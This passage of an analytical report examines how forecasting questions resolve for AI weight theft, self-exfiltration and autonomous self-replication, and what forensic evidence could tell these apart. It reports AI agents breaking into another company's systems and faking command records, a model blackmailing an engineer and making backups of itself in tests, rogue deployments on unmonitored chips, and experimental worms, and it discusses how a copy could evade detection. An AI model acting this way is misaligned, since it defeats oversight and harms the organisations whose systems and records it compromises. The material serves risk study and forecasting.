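If the forecasters thought a real copy had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, their 7% forecast implies a 14% chance that there was one. If they put the chance of confirmation at 25%, it implies 28%. Confirmation could well be difficult, since OpenAI holds most of the relevant records and has said nothing about them. But some forecasters may have entered their probability that the weights left without considering confirmation.

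The word "swarm" is also ambiguous. The agents called themselves a swarm, and most readers will take the word to mean the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face. But some of the agents that got into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate test, and OpenAI says their activity was not part of what led to the Hugging Face break-in. If those agents had copied weights, a strict resolver might answer No because they were not part of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. A more generous one might answer Yes because they used keys left behind by the earlier agents and OpenAI covers both episodes in the same report.

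"Any OpenAI model weights" covers the weights of models other than the one the agents ran on. An agent could steal those without exfiltrating itself, so a Yes would not by itself establish self-exfiltration. It also would not establish autonomous persistence, because the stolen weights might never have been run. A No would not establish that no weights were copied, because, as with Manifold's cyberattack question, it would also cover a copy that nobody noticed or disclosed in time.

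## The Metaculus question on an AI that copies itself

Metaculus also has an older question, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet …*, which is about what copies of a model do once they are running. It belongs to a series on warning signs from AI. Manifold's version, *AI Warning Signs*, sets out the criteria in full and resolves the same way as the Metaculus question.

The question resolves Yes if credible sources report that an AI system has replicated itself onto 50 or more devices before 1 January 2030. The system must be based on a large language model or another foundation model (a large, general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses). Four clauses in the fine print narrow these criteria.

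### What each clause excludes

The threshold of 50 devices excludes a single escaped copy and minor accidents, such as an agent that sets up two spare copies of itself on other servers. But a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own, could easily reach it. If every copy put another copy on a new machine every ten minutes, a single copy would spread to 63 new machines within an hour. The criteria also set no minimum time for the copies to survive, so an outbreak that defenders cleaned up within a few hours would count.

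The clause on control requires that the replication be autonomous and not rely on continued human control. This excludes a hacking campaign in which a person chooses each new target. A system fails this requirement only if, after its escape or release, it needed an intentional signal from a human operator to keep replicating. A victim who clicks on a malicious link doesn't count as an operator, and the system is allowed to send data back to the person behind it.

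That allowance would matter in a world like the one in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). In this fictional scenario, people release AI systems to earn money, and most of them pay some of their income into their deployers' accounts even though nobody can control them any longer. The clause mentions data, not money, but a resolver would presumably treat the two alike.

Under another clause, both accidents and intentional releases count. Without it, a resolver might think the question covered only an AI that escaped, and would have to find out what the system's builders had intended. The clause probably also makes a Yes much more likely. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, says that states have carried out the recent major worm attacks, because better security has made such attacks much harder. It predicts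 that many other actors would exploit worms if AI lowered the skill required.

At least one of the copies must also have been live and have copied itself again. In the clause's example, one instance copies its weights to 50 devices, where they stay permanently dormant, and this does not count. But the requirement is easy to meet. If the original copied itself onto 49 devices, and one of those copies ran and copied itself onto a fiftieth, the other 48 could be files on laptops too weak to run the model.

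Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025*, which resolved No, had a similar rule with no threshold. It required a chain of three computers in which the AI on each computer compromised the next. That is enough to show that a copy can spread by itself. Meeting the Metaculus threshold would add some evidence that the spreading was more than a one-off, but a small outbreak that somebody caught early would not count.

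Finally, at least 10 of the infected devices must have a different owner from the rest. According to the question text, this upholds the words "open internet" in the headline, so an outbreak inside one company's network doesn't count. In the text's example, exactly 50 devices are infected and 41 belong to the same company. Only nine are outside it, so the answer is No, but one more infected device elsewhere would make it Yes. A worm that took over 5,000 machines at one company and nine elsewhere wouldn't count, although it would have done far more damage than one that took over 41 at one company and 10 elsewhere, which would.

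### The route out makes no difference

Suppose a worm built around an AI model appears on 200 computers in 30 countries. An employee may have leaked the weights to a stranger who built the worm, a spy may have stolen them, or the model may have copied itself out of its developer's network and kept going. The question resolves Yes in all three cases, because each clause concerns the spread of the copies and none concerns how the system first got out. The theft questions on Manifold, by contrast, depend on whether somebody took the weights.

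A model that a million people download doesn't count as copying itself, because the people do the copying. This applies whether the developer published the weights or someone leaked or stole them.

The criteria don't mention a developer, so the model need not have escaped from one. A criminal could download an open-weight model with its developer's permission and build a worm from it. In August 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 467* that researchers had built a prototype that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on those computers' chips. This route requires no theft or self-exfiltration and may well be the easiest. A Yes would therefore be weak evidence that any company had lost control of its weights.

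Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent* does distinguish the two origins in its criteria. It resolves to the year in which the question's author first sees compelling evidence of one of two events. Either a malicious actor deliberately designs a virus with a neural network as a component, and it spreads across users' hardware, or an AI "unboxes" itself and spreads to gain computing resources or avoid being turned off. Because the answer is a year in both cases, a reader could not tell from the result which had happened.

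The Manifold text's wording on the escaping AI also requires the resolver to judge the system's motive. If an agent spread because it misunderstood a maintenance task, the resolver would have to decide whether it had made "an effort" to get more computing. The Metaculus text avoids this difficulty by ignoring motive. The Manifold text is clearer about experiments, because it excludes controlled demonstrations of a virus. The Metaculus text has no such exclusion and relies on the ownership clause. If researchers at two universities ran an experiment on 40 machines at one and 10 at the other, the numbers would satisfy that clause. A sensible resolver would probably still say No, because the headline refers to the open internet.

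### Verdicts on seven events

| Event | Verdict | What decides it | Where the text is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | No | The system must replicate itself, and people copied LLaMA | Nothing that affects the verdict |
| Miqu leak, 2024 | No | The same | Nothing that affects the verdict |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No | No known copy of the system ran on another company's machines | Whether a script that a distant model directs is part of the "AI system" |
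| Stolen model that someone releases as a worm | Yes, if it meets the thresholds | Intentional releases count | Whether servers that the system rents are "infected" |
| Open-weight model with a million downloads | No | The system must replicate itself | Nothing that affects the verdict |
| Self-exfiltrated model, one copy on one rented server | No | The threshold of 50 devices | Nothing that affects the verdict |
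| Program that copies itself but calls a model hosted elsewhere | Probably Yes, if it meets the thresholds | The criteria refer to an "AI system" and don't require the weights to move | Whether the model has to move with the program |

LLaMA almost certainly reached far more than 50 devices and 10 outside owners, so it meets the numerical thresholds. But neither LLaMA nor miqu meets all the question's criteria, so a forecaster who remembered only the 50-device threshold would get both cases wrong.

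The July 2026 agents are also easy to misjudge, because the large numbers in the reports count agents, not devices that held a copy. Even if a resolver accepted the script they left on Hugging Face's servers as part of the AI system, nothing in the published accounts suggests that the script copied itself elsewhere, so it would fail the clause on live copies.

The break-in fits a related Manifold question much better. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* covers access to another computer system before 2033 and does not require copying. It stood at 88% in April 2025, with 40 traders.

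The ownership clause is hard to apply to rented servers. If a system uses its own income to rent 60 servers from one cloud company, a single corporation owns every device, and the answer is No. If it rents 45 from one company and 15 from another, it meets the numerical requirements, but it is odd to call a server infected when its owner has rented it out at the usual price. Read strictly, the clause would also exclude a worm that breaks into the rented servers of 60 different customers of the same cloud company, because one company owns the hardware, even though there are 60 victims. A resolver would probably treat the customers as the owners, but the text doesn't define ownership that way.

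### A program that leaves the model behind

The hosted-model case matters because it may be the easiest to bring about. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Today's most capable models would find it quite difficult to copy their weights out and run them elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy its text files, but it depends more on outside resources.

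Fifty such copies seem to count toward Yes. The main argument for Yes is that the criteria cover an AI system "based" on a foundation model. The program, its instructions and its stored memories are a system in that sense, and each new copy can act and copy itself again. The argument for No is that the clause about live copies gives an example of dormant copies in which an instance copies "its weights", so the author may have pictured the weights moving each time. But an example of one excluded case is a poor basis for adding a requirement to the rest of the text.

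The company that hosts the model could also close the account and stop every copy at once. Its ability to do so doesn't breach the clause on control, which depends on whether the system needed a signal from an operator to go on replicating. A company that answers requests without knowing who sends them gives no such signal. The text doesn't settle whether a person who starts the program and then pays the hosting bill every month is giving one. The payment is deliberate, and the copying would stop without it, but "signal" normally means a message to the system, and the payment goes to a third party.

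It is also hard to decide how to treat people who install an agent willingly. Suppose an agent persuades 60 strangers to run a copy because they find it charming. The clause on control makes an exception for a victim who clicks on a link, and like that victim, these people have done what the agent wanted. But each of them has deliberately set up a copy and can switch it off, which makes them operators in the ordinary sense. If people do all the installing, the case begins to look like LLaMA's, except that the agent asked people to install it.

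### Quiet persistence and hidden operators

The question would resolve No for a model that copied itself to one rented server, earned enough to pay the rent and ran for three years without human help, even though this would be a clear case of autonomous persistence. It would also resolve No if the model kept 40 copies running as backups, or if it stayed on a single cloud company's servers. An AI trying to avoid attention would have good reason to behave this way, because security companies notice fast-spreading worms. The question is best at detecting conspicuous cases and can miss the ones that last longest.

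A system that moved from server to server and deleted the copy it left behind is harder to classify. It would exist in only one place at a time, but after 50 moves it would have copied itself onto 50 devices, and every copy except perhaps the last would have been live and copied itself again. The question's text doesn't require the copies to exist at the same time, so on a literal reading it would resolve Yes.

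The clause on control is the hardest to check. Suppose a security company captures a copy of a worm and finds that it regularly reads a public web page. The page might contain a coded go-ahead from the worm's author, or just ordinary information the worm uses. If the copy keeps spreading in an isolated network where it can't reach the page, it probably doesn't rely on a go-ahead. If it stops, the investigators still have to find out whether a person or another copy of the worm was writing the page.

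Whoever released the worm has reasons to keep quiet, and might prefer people to believe that the AI was acting alone. The criteria don't specify where the burden of proof lies. If no one finds an operator, a resolver could assume the AI is autonomous and answer Yes, or require positive evidence of autonomy and answer No. In practice, the answer may depend on whether a credible source happens to describe the worm as "autonomous".

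### The forecasts

On 19 January 2025, the question's Metaculus page showed no forecasters and no community prediction. The 50% next to the invitation to predict was only the starting position for a new forecast.

The Manifold version stood at 82% on 31 January 2025, with 17 traders, and was still at 82% on 7 April, with 18. These figures are too old to quote as a current forecast because they predate the July 2026 break-in and the prototype worm. They also come from a small number of traders.

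The 82% is easier to judge as a yearly rate. From the end of January 2025 to the start of 2030 is about 4.9 years. If the chance p is the same every year, then

1 − (1 − p)^4.9 = 0.82

which gives p ≈ 29%. A forecaster who believed this, and who learned that nothing had qualified by early October 2026, would have 3.2 years left and should have come down to about 67%. Few people would expect the chance to stay constant while models improve, and the events of summer 2026 are a reason to go up. But the calculation shows that 82% for the whole period should not simply carry over as time passes without an outbreak.

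A yearly chance of 29% is not obviously too high, because the threshold is low, intentional releases count, and anyone can download an open-weight model. But most ordinary computers can't run a capable model at a useful speed, so a worm that carries its own weights has to find machines with good chips. Forecasters who thought a worm that uses a hosted model didn't count should therefore have given a noticeably lower figure than those who thought it did, and the overall figure doesn't show which reading the 18 forecasters used.

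In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a very different number on a question that sounds similar. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs* stood at 0.5%, with 41 forecasters. The two figures are compatible because that question had only weeks left to run and required a major event in which the replicating models played an important part. An outbreak on 50 laptops would probably not have been enough.

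Questions about capability can also be mistaken for this one. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had an estimate of 13 May 2026 in November 2025, from three forecasters. A model could have the ability for years before anyone let it operate freely, and tests of ability are usually indirect. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs models through the separate tasks that replication would involve, in a closed environment and partly with simulated services. The institute argues that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate autonomously. It does not claim that a model that can do them all could complete the whole sequence, and even a perfect score would not resolve the question about 50 devices.

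## Cases that mix human theft and autonomous running

People leaked LLaMA and miqu, and people ran every copy. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction, but nobody has shown that a copy of their model left OpenAI. Cases are harder to classify when a person does part of the work and an AI system does the rest. A resolver can classify such a case by how the weights got out, or by who runs the model now and whether it would keep running without them. The two methods often lead to different classifications.

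### A thief starts the model and walks away

Suppose a thief copies a company's weights to a rented server, adds software that lets the model act as an agent, tells it to earn enough to cover its costs, and never comes back. The copy got out by theft, but a year later no human is running it, and it may well keep going.

A thief who "walks away" from a stolen model can still have paid for its server in advance or kept the password. A prepaid server lets the model run unattended, much as a paid-up website does. At one dollar an hour, the running cost that Qu and colleagues cite for some models, a year costs $8,760. The model persists autonomously only if it gets the next year's computing for itself. A password that the thief never uses makes little difference, because the model doesn't depend on it.

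A model can start protecting itself after an escape it didn't arrange. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes a 2025 test designed to make Anthropic's model conclude that it had already left the company's servers and was running on an outside machine. The model made backups without being prompted. Because the scenario was simulated, the test is evidence of how the model tends to behave, not of what it could achieve on a real server.

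This case counts as a theft because the model was taken from a particular victim on a particular date, and the thief's later loss of interest doesn't undo that. But "stolen model" suggests that arresting the thief would end the matter, which it would not do here. Both "theft" and "autonomous persistence" are correct labels, so a question that forces a choice between them is badly worded.

### METR's account of rogue replication

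In November 2024 METR described what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents obtain their own computing power, multiply and operate outside anyone's control. In METR's account, this could begin when a developer publishes the weights, somebody steals or leaks them, or a model copies itself out. A person, such as someone who stole the weights, could also release the agents on purpose.

The agents would then need money, computing power and a way to hide. METR's staff used fraud as an example of income, and estimated that 5% of the market in one common email scam against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Having no legal identity makes it harder for agents to buy chips, but METR thought they could probably overcome this. The agents could also spread themselves over many small, concealed sites, so that no single raid would shut them all down. METR found no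 decisive barrier to growth on a large scale.

These estimates were informed by conversations with experts, not by experiments. The income estimate seems weakest to me, because human criminals already compete for that market and the people defending against them will also have AI.

Agents running autonomously have the same needs however they got out, which is the best argument for classifying cases by their present state. But how they got out still affects timing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with data up to 2025, estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A threat that needs a stolen frontier model could therefore arrive some months before one that needs only a published model. How the agents got out also affects whether hosting firms get a warning. A company that finds a theft in its logs can tell them what to look for, but no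 company has a reason to raise the alarm when a stranger sets a published model running autonomously.

### A person who copies the weights for an agent

An agent that cannot reach its own weight files might persuade, pay or threaten an employee who can. If the employee uploads the files to a server the agent has rented, the case falls between a leak and a self-exfiltration. A person moved the files, but the agent caused the move, and there may be no person at the receiving end.

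There is some evidence that agents will try to manipulate people. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* describes UK AISI's 2026 account of agents that posed as nonexistent people to try to get a harmful change accepted by an open-source software project in real use. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reproduced a post in which Eric Geller called this serious but pointed out that the models were not set up as they would be in the real world. In another test The Decoder described, Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that a newer model might replace it, and threatened to leak the responsible engineer's private information in 84% of runs. Neither case involved asking anyone for model weights.

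When an AI agent gets an employee to upload its weights, I would call it self-exfiltration through an accomplice if the agent began the plan and controls the server. If a foreign spy had bribed the same employee, most people would say the spy stole the weights, and the agent is in the spy's position. A resolver who classes the case by the employee's act will call it a leak, which has some merit because the employee had a choice and the company's controls on its staff failed. If an employee felt sorry for a model and uploaded it unasked, it is a leak.

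The copy's present state doesn't help much here, at least at first, because the agent may be running it, or the employee may have kept the password and be running it for fun.

### An intruder who sends an agent

A person can also direct an AI agent to break into a company and take its model weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack around thirty organisations, with AI agents automating roughly 80–90% of the operation. If such an attack took a model's weights, it would be human theft even if AI agents did most of the work, because people chose the target and would hold the weights.

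The distinction between theft and autonomous action gets less clear as the human's instructions get vaguer. An intruder might tell an agent to bring back anything valuable, and the agent might choose to take a model's weights. This still seems to be theft because the human intended to steal something, even though the agent chose what to take.

The case is harder to classify if the intruder takes over a session of the developer's own coding agent and instructs it to upload its own weights. The developer's logs would record the model copying its weights out of the company's systems. This isn't self-exfiltration, because a human directed it, but the human's instruction may be the hardest part to find. A question that asked only whether a model had "copied its own weights" to an outside server would resolve Yes.

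In all these versions, judging by the first step gives the same answer as judging by the present state, as long as the intruder stays to run the copy. If the intruder leaves it running and disappears, the case becomes the same as that of the absent thief.

### A model that runs without permission inside its developer

In this case the weights stay with the developer. The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses "rogue deployment" for a model that runs outside the safeguards its developer intended. It points out that the AI itself, insiders, outside hackers or a combination of these could be responsible. For example, an agent might start a second copy of itself on idle, unmonitored chips to finish a job sooner.

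In a podcast episode about a 2026 METR report, Robert Wiblin argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they are given, and that extra computing helps with hard problems, which gives models a motive to seek it. He says METR found that agents could start small rogue deployments inside the companies that developed them but were poor at parts of the job.

When a copy is hidden in the developer's own data centre, the developer pays for the computing and could switch the copy off, but doesn't know it exists. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, when for days it could have stopped its agents but didn't know it needed to. Classifying the case by its present state reflects the danger, since the hidden copy has far better chips than one on a cheap rented server. But it also includes many trivial cases, such as a test job that an engineer forgot to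 stop. To exclude those, the resolver has to go back to the first step and ask who started the copy and whether they got round any controls to do it.

An agent running unwatched is neither a leak nor a theft. It might become one, and it faces one fewer obstacle than a monitored agent would.

### An agent that plans on other people's models

Symantec, a security company, reported in October 2026 on an attack tool that has no AI model of its own. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the tool searches for AI services that their owners have left open to the internet and sends them its instructions. Those models then plan the attacks while their owners pay for the computing.

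Symantec found this out by running a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were scouting or trying out stolen keys. Someone also sent the decoy the tool's full working prompt, expecting a live model to carry it out.

Human operators, whom Symantec did not name, set the model's goals, which were to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model was meant to work through up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, which would take about eleven and a half days at ten seconds per step. The operators called one set of instructions "Skynet" mode, after the AI in the *Terminator* films, so headlines could easily misdescribe the case as an AI that had escaped human control.

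No weights leaked, because the hijacked models stayed on their owners' machines. The operators could only send requests and get answers, which is also all the access that the people who got into Claude Mythos were shown to have. The case wasn't autonomous persistence either, because people chose the goals, wrote the instructions, and either pointed the tool at the decoy themselves or had a program do it. The decoy captured the instructions without carrying them out, so Symantec learned what the model was supposed to do for 100,000 steps but not whether any model could do it.

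Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its *Proof Over Prediction* describes a similar incident in which a person also picked the target. Someone set up an autonomous hacking agent on hijacked AI infrastructure, aimed it at a French online shop, and ordered it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

A fairly small change would turn Symantec's tool into a case of autonomous persistence. If the operators lost interest, and the tool went on finding exposed models and paying for its own server with the currency it mined, it would be keeping itself running. No weights would have moved, so the question "How did the copy get out?" would not apply. Each owner could close their own service, but the tool would move on to the next one. Classifying the case by its first step would label it misuse of computer services and miss the autonomous persistence that followed.

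### Why the weights may not need to move

Some people expect the first AI systems that spread by themselves to work roughly like this, with the model hosted elsewhere. Only small files would have to move, as with agents such as OpenClaw. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, who asked readers to consider how much noise it would make to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine. If the agent's own files totaled ten megabytes, copying them would take one ten-thousandth of the traffic. The agent could then get its answers from a commercial service, using a paid account or a stolen key, or from exposed models like those that Symantec's tool looked for.

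On this view, a question that waits for weights to move would miss the first real case.

The main objection is that the hosting company can still close the account, and a stream of hacking requests gives it good reason to. No hosting company monitors exposed private servers, but their owners can take them offline as soon as they notice the bill. A system that keeps its own copy of its weights is harder to shut down, so an agent that could do this would have a strong reason to.

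An AI may also be able to keep running without its human attacker when no model has been stolen. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has broken into. It uses no commercial AI service, so no provider could refuse its requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) infers that a worm of this kind, once it had spread widely enough, might keep working after its original attacker had gone.

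### Tests of the separate skills

UK AISI's RepliBench breaks replication into 20 tests. AISI reported results on 11 of them, which cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and persisting there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI generally gives each model ten attempts at a task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

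The models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing, and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access. A real replication needs all the stages in a row. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete the sequence

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the late stages are harder, or higher, because an agent can often try again. AISI's own caveat is that the tests are simplified, that a real system would also have to stay undetected, and that success in them doesn't guarantee success outside. It judged the models of the time unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of one trying to replicate spontaneously.

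*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that tested whole sequences. Agents were given a network with vulnerable machines and told to copy a model onto one. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that ran on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were copying Qwen's weights because their own are private. Readers might mistake the 81% for the rate at which Opus copied itself. The new copy was a Qwen model, so any further copying would presumably succeed at Qwen's rate.

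O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. He did not know of anyone who had done this in the wild with a locally run language model.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a larger network of 33 isolated machines. Over fifteen seven-day experiments, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. It also exploited three security flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm stealthy, so the experiment is good evidence that such a worm can adapt but weak evidence that it could avoid detection.

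On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests aimed at household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version with some security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the tests to do so. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. That order suggests Anthropic, too, expects the first replicators not to carry their own weights.

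Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the number of copies might take days to double. At three days per doubling, a single copy would pass the 50 devices in the Metaculus question after about 17 days. Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The forecast is an extrapolation, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests.

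In the three 2026 experiments, researchers started the agents themselves, without a theft or an escape. An outsider could do the same with a published model.

### First step or present state

| Case | Class by first step | Class by present state |
|---|---|---|
| Thief starts the model and leaves | Theft | Autonomous persistence, once it obtains its own computing |
| Employee copies the weights for an agent | Leak, or self-exfiltration through an accomplice | Depends on who controls the receiving server |
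| Intruder sends an agent | Theft | Stolen copy with a human operator |
| Model runs without permission inside its developer | Unauthorised use by an agent, insider or intruder | Hidden, but the developer can stop it once it finds it |
| Agent uses models hosted by others | Misuse of a service, with no weights moved | Human-operated in Symantec's case, though it need not stay so |

Classifying a case by its first step is practical because that step happens only once. A stolen model might run by itself in March, be controlled by a criminal gang in June and run by itself again by September. A verdict based on its present state would change each time, while one based on the first step would remain theft. The first step is also the one that a company's security can prevent, so it suits questions about how well companies protect their models.

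Classifying a case by its first step works badly when that step was legitimate, as when someone downloads an open-weight model with its developer's permission and lets it run autonomously. Classifying by the model's present state covers that case and is closer to what most people fear when they ask about losing control of AI. However, a resolver then has to establish that nobody is running the system on a stated date, and a system with a hidden operator would look much the same from outside.

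## Evidence that could show which case occurred

Suppose a company that rents out servers finds a copy of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) running on eight of its machines. The account holder does not answer emails. The developer says it did not authorize the copy, and nobody has claimed responsibility for it. An employee may have leaked the weights, a hacker may have stolen them, or the model, acting as an agent, may have copied them out itself.

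Four kinds of evidence can help show which case occurred. Identity evidence shows which model the copy is. Custody evidence shows how the weights left the developer. Operation evidence shows who runs the copy now, and continuation evidence shows whether it would keep running without that operator. Different companies hold this evidence, and some of it disappears within hours.

### Which model it is

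The developer can compare the copy with its original weights. As with miqu, a match would not show who or what moved the file.

The exact version of the copied model can help show when and where the copying happened. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and some exist only briefly on a few machines. If the copy matches a checkpoint that the developer saved on 3 March and deleted on 9 March, the copying probably happened in those six days, and the investigator needs one week of logs from a few machines. If the copy matches the version that the developer serves to customers, the file may have been stored on thousands of machines for months, including some that belong to cloud partners.

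### How the weights left

An access log records which account opened a file, and a network log records how much data was sent and where it went. A session record lists the commands a person or agent ran during one stretch of work.

After a leak, the developer's logs may show nothing unusual, because an authorised account opened the files in the ordinary way or the copying happened on a customer's computer, as it apparently did with miqu. A theft is more likely to leave signs of a break-in, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a new administrator account. After a self-exfiltration, the agent's session should contain the commands that read the weight files and sent them out, with no earlier request from a person to do so.

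The transfer itself is weaker evidence of who made it. Sending 600 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 80 minutes, and the spike in traffic would be easy to spot. Spread over 30 days, the same transfer comes to 20 gigabytes a day, which could go unnoticed in a large company's traffic. Either a human thief or an AI agent could send the weights this slowly.

Any of these records may be missing. Some storage systems log reads of individual files only if someone has turned that on, companies delete old logs, and an intruder with administrator rights can delete new ones. Cloud services also issue temporary credentials, so the log may name a credential that has since expired. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a proposal for investigating cloud break-ins, therefore requires investigators to trace activity back to the permanent account. It also stresses the order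 of events, the gaps between them and the difference between failed and successful access. Forty failed attempts to open the weight files, followed by one success with a newly found password, suggest someone or something without permission. A successful read on the first attempt suggests permitted access, though a thief with a working stolen password would leave the same entry.

### An agent working under a person's name

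A server checks the password, key or token (a string of characters that stands in for a password) sent with each request and records which account it belongs to, but not who is using that account.

Suppose an engineer, Maria, lets a coding agent work on her laptop under her own login, and the log shows that her account opened the weight files and uploaded them at 02:10. The log entry would be the same whether Maria sent the files herself (a leak), a hacker used her stolen password (a theft), or the agent uploaded them while she slept (a self-exfiltration).

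The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to websites, told NIST, the US standards agency, that investigators cannot determine whether a person or an agent was responsible when both use one set of credentials (*Response to NIST Request for Information*, 2026). Its members had seen private equity firms give AI assistants their partners' logins, and insurers run agents that decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that keys and simple tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

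Both organisations recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for, so that a log would read "agent 7, acting for Maria". This would distinguish Maria's actions from her agent's, but a hacker who took over the agent's session would also appear as agent 7. A record that Maria approved the upload would not settle which case occurred either, since NIST warns that people who receive many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. If she did that, she did not direct the agent to copy its weights, and it would be odd to call the result a leak.

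Maria's laptop may hold better evidence. The core of its operating system can record which program started the upload, and that record would be harder for an agent to alter than the agent's own log. Investigators need access to the laptop to read that record.

### What the agent was told

Even when the logs show that an agent made the copy, the investigator has to find out whether a person told it to. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, proposes sorting each action into one of four categories: the user directly told the agent to do it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence is not enough to decide.

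Ambiguous instructions would cause the most argument. If Maria asked the agent to back up everything important, and it uploaded its own weights to an outside server, a strict resolver might say that she had directed the copying. A more generous one would say she had not, because she never mentioned the weights.

An investigator can also misjudge from the records who gave an order. An OpenClaw agent can start helper agents, and a helper's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as messages from a "user", so someone who had only that transcript could conclude that a person gave the order. When an agent runs a scheduled task, no message comes just before it, so an investigator could conclude that the agent acted on its own, although a person may have written the schedule weeks earlier.

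Some evidence disappears quickly. By default, OpenClaw deletes entries from its register of helper agents 60 minutes after creating them, though the transcripts often stay on the disk. OpenClaw never stores the model's complete input for each action. The model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a record of its intent, but some AI companies now show only summaries of it, and tests have found that models often leave out what influenced their answers.

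A command that appears in the program's log but not in the transcript suggests that a person or the agent edited the transcript. OpenAI's agents faked the record of some commands in July 2026, so the log and transcript are worth comparing. The study examined one agent program on one operating system, so other agents may leave more or fewer traces.

### Why a thief might blame the model

A thief gains a lot if the theft looks like an escape. Investigators would study the model instead of looking for a buyer, an employee who sold the weights might keep their job, and a foreign state might avoid sanctions. Faking an escape would also take little effort. Someone with access could tell a coding agent to copy the weights, then delete the instruction. They could leave notes on a rented server in which the model appears to plan its own survival.

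Spies have long staged operations to look like someone else's work. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, people who do this online want to undermine public confidence in the attribution. They are not necessarily trying to fool intelligence services, which have evidence besides technical traces. False evidence pointing to the model could similarly leave a resolver who relies on published reports unable to decide, even if it did not convince the developer's own investigators.

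The developer also has an interest in the answer, because losing its weights to a foreign spy reflects better on it than building a model it could not control. Since the developer holds most of the custody records, its finding of theft deserves an outside check as much as a finding of escape does.

### Who pays and who gives the orders

The hosting company knows who opened the account, how the customer paid and where the logins came from. Banks usually keep payment records for years. Such records are hard to avoid when running a large model, because it needs many expensive chips. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems beyond human control. One of them, a cybersecurity director, said that the most capable models need at least eight to 16 chips, and 72 or more for some designs. At an assumed price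 of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $17,000 a month and 72 cost about $156,000.

Someone who obtained a leaked copy will often have rented the servers under their own name, while a thief is more likely to use a false name. A copy that got out by itself would need a stolen card, a hacked account or its own earnings to get servers. But a human thief can also use a stolen card, and in either case the payment record would show the card's innocent owner. Payment records are therefore strong evidence only when they identify the real operator.

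A copy is easier to investigate when it runs on rented servers. When it runs on hardware its operator owns, there is no bill or hosting company, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that almost no traces are visible from outside. A complaint from someone who dealt with the agent may be the only public sign that it exists.

Instructions are harder to trace than payments. The hosting company can see that messages arrive but often cannot read them because they are encrypted, though the server's disk may hold the text. A copy that does nothing until it receives a prompt clearly has an operator. An agent that runs in a loop may have received its only instruction on the first day, from a thief who then left it alone, so a month without instructions shows only that nobody directed it during that month.

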